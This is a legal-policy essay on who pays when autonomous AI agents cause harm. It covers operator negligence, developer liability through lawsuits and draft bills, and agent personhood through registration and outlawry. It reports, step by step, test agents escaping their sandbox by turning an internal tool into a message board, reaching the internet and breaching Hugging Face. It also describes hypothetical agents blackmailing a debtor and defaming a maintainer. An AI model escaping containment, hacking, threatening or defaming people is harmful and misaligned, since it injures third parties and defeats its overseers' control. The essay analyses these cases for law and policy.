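Someone harmed by an agent would normally sue its operator for negligence. They would have to show that the operator owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose an agent publishes posts unsupervised and has a 1 in 500 chance each week of doing $50,000 of harm. If the operator read the posts first, the chance would fall to 1 in 5,000. Reading them would prevent an average of $90 of harm a week, so if it took only $20 worth of time a week, an operator who didn't do it would probably be negligent.

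A careful operator owes nothing under this rule, so victims bear the remaining $10 a week. Agency law is stricter because it makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every precaution. But it assumes the employee is a legal person who committed a wrong, and an AI agent isn't a legal person. Legislators could still extend agency law to AI agents. Operators would then pay for accidents as well as carelessness, and would have to consider whether an agent is worth running at all.

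Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that an owner may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what their agent decided. California has ruled out one form of this argument. Since January, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026), though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

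Liability is hardest to assign for wrongs that require intent. Suppose an operator tells an agent to collect an overdue invoice, and the agent emails the customer threatening to reveal an affair. Blackmail generally requires a person who means to gain something by a threat. The operator knew nothing about the email, and no court can convict the agent, so it is possible that nobody committed the crime even though the customer was threatened. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the operator read the threat and left the agent running, or took the money knowing how the agent got it. This gives operators a reason not to check what their agents do.

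A law can judge an AI agent's act by what it would be if a person did it. The July text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from the office of Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, has a definition that covers conduct that occurs without meaningful human oversight and would be extortion or theft if an individual committed it. The definition doesn't require anyone to pay damages, and Trahan has since revised the bill. But a legislature could use similar wording to let victims recover money without proving what the operator intended. Imprisoning an operator without that proof would be much harder to justify.

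All of this depends on finding the operator. In the example above, an operator who reads the agent's posts saves an average of $90 a week in damages if every victim sues successfully. If only one victim in ten can trace the operator, the saving falls to $9, which is less than the $20 it costs to read the posts.

### The developer

Developers are easier to find because large models are expensive to train and, as Leibo and colleagues point out, come from a small number of identifiable organisations. A developer can also retrain its model, which changes every instance that runs on the new version. Victims have therefore sought redress first from the best-known developer.

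#### The Hugging Face lawsuits

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST relies heavily on technical reports by OpenAI and the research nonprofit METR. According to LASST, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills without the filters that normally keep models from risky cyber activity. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, only an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. They turned the tool into a message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and took administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline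 on 5 July but resumed the tests two days later, and the agents soon had a new message board.

On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to controlling several clusters of machines. According to LASST, about 700 agents were involved.

The California computer crime law that LASST invokes applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes access to it. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST cites METR's finding that some agents, in their reasoning, described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical". But an agent isn't an employee, whose knowledge a court would normally attribute to the company.

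What OpenAI's staff knew is more useful to LASST's case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The decision to resume testing on 7 July supports this. But OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. A court could decide that OpenAI knew its agents had escaped from a test but did not know they would break into another company.

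LASST also has to show that it suffered an injury of its own, because it isn't the company the agents hacked. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, wasn't taking action.

The group wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It isn't asking for damages. Breaking such an order can bring penalties for contempt of court, but because the order would cover only knowing access, the parties would have the same dispute after the next incident. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

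California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He doesn't have to show that any staff time was diverted. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state also lists earlier cases, including DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation. More lawsuits may follow, because OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

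The state wants an order to stop the harm, the surrender of improper gains, and $2,500 per violation. The fine would depend on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted incidents, eighty would come to $200,000, less than OpenAI spends in half a day on its current review of its agents' activity. If it counted agents, seven hundred would come to $1.75 million. If it counted the people OpenAI misled, a million would come to $2.5 billion, a significant sum even for OpenAI. The company responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces.

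According to Bot Mutiny, Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction on 28 September to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. This penalty would be harder to treat as a cost of doing business.

OpenAI was both the developer and the operator in the Hugging Face case, so the two lawsuits over the breach don't test whether a developer should pay when someone else runs an agent on its model.

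#### The SAFE AI Act draft

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. These are people outside the arrangement between the developer and its customer, as Scott Shambaugh was when MJ Rathbun attacked him. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally.

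The bill's sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and are still asking experts for comments. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but not liability to third parties. This matters to victims because civil penalties normally go to the government, while damages go to the person harmed.

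There is a good case for making developers pay. They can afford it, they can test a model before release, and the training they give it also affects agents whose operators no community could trace. The main objection is that a developer doesn't control how strangers use its model. A line such as "Don't stand down" in an agent's instructions may do more to cause an attack than anything in the weights. If developers were liable, they might charge every customer more or refuse to serve people who run unsupervised agents, though a volunteer community might welcome that refusal.

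It can also be hard to tell which developer to sue. Leibo and colleagues note that one agent may combine a model from one company, extra training from another and data from a third. MJ Rathbun used several models, and nothing in its attack shows which one wrote it.

Lawmakers could divide liability between the developer and the operator. A proposal Dick Durbin introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) has separate sections on the liability of developers and of deployers, the people or companies that put an AI system to use. Trahan's CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026) describes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Bot Mutiny reports that at a hearing around the start of October, senators from both parties raised the idea of liability for damage caused by agents.

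None of these proposals is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the liability rule is one of them and Congress passed the Act in January 2027, the rule would take effect in July 2028. Even then, a small community might not find it worth suing. If cleaning up DseWiki took 50 hours, the loss at $30 an hour would be only $1,500. A lawyer would cost more than that, and a court might not count volunteers' time as a financial loss. A fixed minimum payment for each incident would make suing more worthwhile.

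### The agent

Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto suggest making an AI agent itself a kind of legal person when there is nobody to sue. This could happen if an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, or if an operator hides behind anonymous companies.

They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. An agent could have a duty to pay for harm without a right to vote, much like a company. Personhood in this sense wouldn't give the agent human rights or require anyone to decide whether it is conscious.

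Proposals to hold an AI agent itself liable draw mainly on maritime law, in which a court can arrest a ship. Because a ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies, the victim can bring a claim against the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victim.

#### Registration and outlawry

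An agent needs a stable legal identity before a court can do anything similar. Leibo and colleagues build on a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh to make certain AI agents register as legal persons. A registrar might check who operates the agent, examine its code and require a deposit. The agent would then receive a title giving it the right to do business, which a court could revoke.

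The paper describes several penalties and safeguards that could follow from registration. Each has an obvious weak point.

| Measure | What it does | How an agent or operator might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked registration | Ends the agent's right to do business | Deal with people who don't check |
| Outlawry | Makes others refuse the agent service and lets them seize its assets | Work in the informal economy |
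| Asset seizure | Takes money from the agent's account | Keep the account nearly empty |
| Inherited reputation | Applies a creator's bad record to the agents it creates | Hide who created the new agent |
| Non-transferable identity | Stops an owner from selling an agent's good name | Secretly hand over the login |

Medieval courts used outlawry when they had no police to enforce a judgment. They withdrew the law's protection from an offender, so anyone could legally attack the outlaw. In the version for AI agents, other agents would have to refuse to deal with the outlaw or risk penalties themselves. Companies that supply models could check a list of sanctioned agents before answering a request. This would spread the work of enforcement, which is attractive to a community with few volunteers. But if others may keep what they seize from an outlaw, they have a reason to get wealthy agents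 outlawed on weak evidence.

Inherited reputation is a defence against whitewashing, in which an operator clones an agent to escape its bad record. Leibo and colleagues compare such a clone to a phoenix company, which an owner starts to avoid a previous company's debts. In one version of their system, each agent has its own record, and an operator with a sanctioned agent may create new ones only on probation. In another, an agent can't operate without a supervisor and a place in an organisation. After a serious breach, the supervisor might lose some of its capacity, the agent's peers might go on probation, and later agents from the same creator would face extra checks.

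As with Arbel and colleagues' twins, shared penalties make sense for a company that runs thousands of copies with one goal, but they are much less fair to a student whose agent happens to have the same supervisor as someone else's.

#### Giving agents something to lose

An agent with no property has no money to lose. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that this is a reason to give AI systems some rights in private law, such as the right to own property. As Leibo and colleagues summarise their game-theoretic argument, an AI with property can be deterred in the same way as a person or company, because a court can take its property.

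In the deterrence formula, property raises the loss *L*. But a $10,000 fine will deter an agent that holds $10,000 only if the agent has a use for the money beyond the present task. Money also makes an agent more capable, since the agent can rent more computers, hire a lawyer, or pay people to do things it can't do itself. Legislators would therefore have to decide how much property an agent may hold, since smaller sums are safer but deter less.

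### Objections to penalties on the agent

Many people will suspect that punishing the agent lets its operator escape liability. Roman law shows how that could happen. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund for doing business, called a *peculium*, and the owner's liability stopped at the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version, in which an agent must have registered capital or insurance. If an operator put $1,000 into the fund and the agent did $40,000 of damage, a Roman-style limit would leave the victim $39,000 short.

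A law could, however, require a fund for each agent without limiting liability to that fund, so the victim could still pursue the operator for the rest. Insurance might work better than a fund because it can cover a large loss without tying up much money. Insurers would also have a reason to charge more for an unsupervised agent, so even an operator who never expects a lawsuit would save money by supervising it.

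Another objection is that an agent may have no interests that a penalty can affect. In the simulated town, Anchor kept offending after dozens of sanctions. The comparison with ships doesn't answer this objection. Arresting a ship puts pressure on its owner, who wants a valuable ship back, but the owner of an agent can copy its files for almost nothing. A court would have to seize something harder to replace, such as money or a registration with years of good conduct behind it.

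Leibo and colleagues reply that a penalty can still remove a faulty agent or warn others, which is a good defense of sanctions as containment. But they consider reform perhaps the most important purpose of sanctions, and they compare sanctions to the corrective feedback that lets a model learn. Revoking an agent's title changes nothing in the agent, so it isn't feedback of that kind.

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher raised a different problem, which he called the "retribution gap". When people suffer harm, they tend to look for someone who deserves punishment. If a robot causes the harm by itself, its makers and users may not deserve blame, and most people don't think a robot can deserve it either. Danaher worried that the public might then punish a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law.

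Leibo and colleagues cite Christina Mulligan's argument that punishing the robot can satisfy the victim's need for justice. That may be true for some victims, but if switching off an agent satisfies the public, the operator who let it run unsupervised may face less pressure. The responsibility gap is also narrower than it first appears, because an insurer can compensate a victim without anybody deserving blame, and an operator who ignores repeated complaints deserves some blame for that, even if they never wanted the harm.

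### A defamatory post

Suppose an agent writes on its blog that Elena, who maintains a popular software library, takes bribes to reject other people's code. The claim is false, and it costs her a $40,000 contract. The agent's operator registered with a throwaway email address and hid their network address.

Elena could sue an unnamed operator and ask a court to order the blog's host to hand over its records. The records contain only the throwaway address, so the case would end there and Elena would bear the whole loss. If she did find the operator, she would still have to prove fault, and Section 1714.46 wouldn't supply that proof. In the United States, a private person generally has to show at least carelessness, while a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A court might treat Elena as a public figure in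 a dispute about her library, and an operator who never read the post could say they didn't know what it contained.

The blog's host probably wouldn't have to pay either, because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law. Hosts might then remove posts by Elena's critics along with the false post, to be safe.

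To sue the developer, Elena has to find out which model wrote the post. The developer may have a record of the request if the agent used a commercial service, but there may be no record outside the operator's computer if the operator ran an open-weight model at home. Under current law, she would also have to show that the developer was at fault, which would be difficult if thousands of other people use the same general-purpose model without trouble.

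Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the developer might owe her the full $40,000. But the draft covers *unintended* actions, and the developer could reply that the operator probably told the agent to write the post. Nobody could easily settle this without the operator. Even in the MJ Rathbun case, where the operator came forward, it is still unclear whether the agent acted without direction. For this route to work, the law would have to presume that an act was unintended unless the developer could show otherwise. A developer that kept good records could then use them to defend itself.

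If the agent had registered with a $10,000 deposit, Elena could claim that money, and the registrar could revoke the agent's title. She would still be $30,000 short unless the agent also had insurance. If its operator had never registered it, she would get nothing. Model suppliers and web hosts that require registration would already refuse to serve it, but the operator could run an open-weight model at home and use a web host that doesn't require registration. The post would stay online until somebody persuaded that host to take it down.
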